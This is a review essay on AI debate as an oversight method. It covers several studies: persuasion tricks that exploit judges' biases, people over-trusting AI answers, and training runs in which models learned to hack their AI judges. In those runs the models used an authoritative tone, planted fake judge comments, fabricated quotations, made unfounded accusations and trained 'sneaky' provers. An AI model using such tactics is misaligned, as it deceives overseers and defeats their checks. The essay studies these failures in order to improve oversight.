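Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much such tricks sway people. They had AI models debate who did it in four detective stories with known solutions, with one model accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They told both not to invent facts. They then had a model rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. Some versions relied on anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. Others were longer, used technical language or contained logical fallacies. Including the unaltered versions, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, earning a bonus for the right answer.

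The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). When judges are fairly evenly split, this multiplies the odds by about 1.4, a much weaker effect than that of the trick in the example. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The longer speeches also included another supporting reason, so their effect may not be purely rhetorical.

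Two features of the design probably made the tricks look stronger than they would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues tried each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the new wording. A live opponent could have translated the jargon or pointed out the fallacy. But training would search for effective tricks far more thoroughly than this selection did.

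Speaking order also seemed to matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time in both cases. But the order was the same in every version of a given story, with the true accusation first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference could therefore come from two stories being easier than the others. In the earlier debates on moral questions, by contrast, an AI judge tended to favour the second speaker.

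If about equal numbers of people saw each order, judges were right only about 52% of the time overall. Truth therefore had almost no advantage in these debates to begin with, and when only the side making the false accusation used a trick, an 8.6-point shift was enough to make that side more likely to win.

After giving their verdict, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a trick may protect people from it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

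Of the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. But nobody assigned participants to look for it, and they may have mentioned it mainly in stories where it clearly pointed to the culprit.

### Judges who trust the answer they are checking

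Seeing the AI system's answer can also bias a judge. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final probability.

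GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants ended up right on about 74%. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer should move to 79% after finding no contradiction and to 23% after finding one. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 68%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, much as listeners in the disclosure games trusted silence too much.

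Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants gave more right answers when they exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot, and did best when they exchanged none. They may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and copies a chatbot that is right on 75% of the others will score 85% without catching any mistakes. This method stops working as supervision when the questions are too hard for the person to answer any of them alone.

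Showing people arguments for both sides did not solve the problem. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older chatbot, people who could consult the chatbot were right 69% of the time. Those who also read AI-written arguments for each answer were right 73% of the time, and the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. Each answer had a single argument and there were no replies, so the experiment is a weak test of debate. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges do better than they did when a leading model simply defended its own answer.

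### Training a model to convince a judge

Unlike the previous two studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to fool its judge. It used competition mathematics, so the researchers could check every verdict against the right answer. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model that did not change during training. The model being trained was larger. It started slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it.

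In the one-sided version, the model, in the role of Alice, wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge voted. Bob's reward was the share of votes against Alice. In both versions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

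Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions rose and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. Alice had learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained these comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

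This fits the third row of the table above, where the judge accepts almost everything. Human judges can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025), cited by Kenton and colleagues, reports that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Training a model on its own verdicts isn't safe either. Zhou argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) that such training wrongly assumes that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown reflects whether the answer is correct.

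Tricks that exploit the judge can also be easier to learn than the subject. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, judge hacking set in faster. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model that learns from a few problems that an authoritative tone sways the judge can use that tone on all the others.

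### What the critic added

With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. At its peak, accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the one-sided version. A model that trained on the right answers themselves reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The 2-point gain is small and less certain than the researchers' statistics suggest, which treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The lasting accuracy matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop the one-sided training.

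Honesty was only part of how Bob won. The instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often did. By the end, Bob rarely conceded and had learned to point out skipped steps and quibble about a problem's wording. Bob behaved the same way when the instructions instead asked for the strongest evidence against Alice, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

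The critic, Bob, could also exploit the judge's preference for longer critiques. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem. A blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. In the main runs, the researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for going over. Even then, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained irrefutable flaws.

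Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's dishonesty is tolerable because the developer discards Bob after training and keeps only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a lawyer who must argue a case whatever the facts. But one model plays both parts, so training Bob to bluff also changes the network that later writes Alice's answers. The experiment measured whether those answers were correct but did not test whether the model had become more willing to deceive in other tasks.

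Bob learned to recognize correct solutions more easily than it learned to convince the judge. In a side experiment, the researchers used the right answers to train one version of Bob to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned this reasonably well. They rewarded another version for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes too erratic. If so, making the critic better informed would not help much unless the judge also improved.

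### Critics that fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also using mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh and unfounded attacks, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In the longer format, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then denounce it in the last speech, when nobody could reply. This made the judge's verdicts less reliable, whereas debate kept verdicts stable in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

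The last row of the earlier table shows how solutions could improve while the judge got worse. The judge there accepts only 4% of right answers, but it accepts even fewer wrong ones, so the model still gains a little by being right. That small gain may disappear as the critic becomes even more persuasive.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models and problems. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their problems, and the solutions were easy to judge. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting how long it could reason. A critic whose opponent is usually right has few real errors to find, and may learn to invent some. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so Alice made more mistakes and Bob could still get better at finding them.

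The tight word limit probably mattered too, because without it Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic dominate. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players. The two experiments therefore disagree less than their main results suggest. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

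### Word limits and extra rounds

A word limit reduces the critic's bonus, but it also reduces what an honest critic can explain. A hundred words are enough to say that 7 × 8 is not 54, but may not be enough to explain a subtle error in a long proof to a judge who has never studied the subject. The limit also targets one weakness that the researchers had already noticed, and a critic that can no longer win by length will look for another weakness to exploit.

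An extra round gives the other side a chance to answer a bluff. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened judge that could not reason privately and had to keep its response under 50 words. Bob then fabricated quotations from Alice's solution and made false accusations, and the judge often believed them. When Alice could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate training with the stronger judge. Alice's replies also used capitals and accusations, so the improvement may partly come from the two sides' rhetoric cancelling out.

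With the stronger judge, the extra round did not help. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, though their debaters had not trained to win. Rebuttals may be worth adding mainly when a judge is weak enough to fall for false accusations.

Human judges sometimes end a debate too soon. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the debates between people that the judge got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after a single round. They suggest, but did not test, requiring at least one more round after the first, or after a judge changes sides.

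### Checklists and research guides

Liu and colleagues propose that judges work through a checklist before deciding, asking how well the evidence supports each side, whether the logic is valid and whether each debater answered the other's points. Similar checklists have made court verdicts more consistent. But consistency alone is a poor test, because judges who share a bias can consistently reach the wrong verdict.

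The evidence from AI oversight is discouraging. Half the participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for those without the questions. For the problems GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Some participants followed the questions anyway, and when they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4's answer, they took that as confirmation. A checklist from an independent expert might work better, since a model that hasn't detected its own error is unlikely to write questions that expose it.

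### Juries with different weaknesses

According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In a talk on the same idea, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris adds that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can amplify errors that the jurors share.

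An invented example shows why. Three jurors vote independently, and each is normally right 90% of the time. If a dishonest debater exploits a juror's particular weakness, that juror is right only 30% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Weaknesses exploited | Jurors all have the same weakness | Each juror has a different one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| One | 22% | 86% |
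| Two | 22% | 47% |
| Three | 22% | 22% |

If all three jurors share a weakness that the debater exploits, the jury does worse than a single juror, who would be right 30% of the time. If their weaknesses differ, a debater that can exploit only one of them persuades one juror, and the other two usually outvote that juror. But a debater that trains for long enough against the same jury may learn to exploit a second juror's weakness, and then the majority is right less than half the time.

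Measurements on AI judges suggest that different weaknesses are hard to find. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a jury's share of wrong votes varies by chance. If each of K jurors errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between two jurors' errors, then

variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K

If jurors' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging nine jurors reduces the error variance to a ninth of a single juror's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, nine jurors reduce it only to about 56%, and no number of jurors can reduce it below half. In tests of small language models as judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Choosing jurors whose mistakes differ could help more, but it requires knowing which cases each juror gets wrong, which nobody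 can tell without the right answers.

In experiments with panels, voting helped people, but discussion helped only AI panels that mixed different models. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater in those experiments a fixed claim to defend. They note that this tests how juries do on average, not against a debater who can search for the claim most likely to fool them. The case for juries as a defence against judge hacking is therefore still mostly theoretical.

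### Answers that a weak checker can follow

Another approach is to train the model to write answers that are easy to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this for school mathematics with a "prover-verifier game". They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that a small checking model accepted, and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that the checker accepted. They also kept retraining the checker to tell the two apart. The checker became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at checking the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's, so the training had also made the sneaky model better at deceiving people.

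Retraining the checker removes weaknesses that a fixed judge would keep, but it requires correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks debate is meant for. Without retraining the judge, Kenton and colleagues tried to make solutions easier to check by having Alice write short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary one-sided training and then fell faster. They suspect that Alice put effort into the format at the expense of the mathematics. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one also failed and sped up judge hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.
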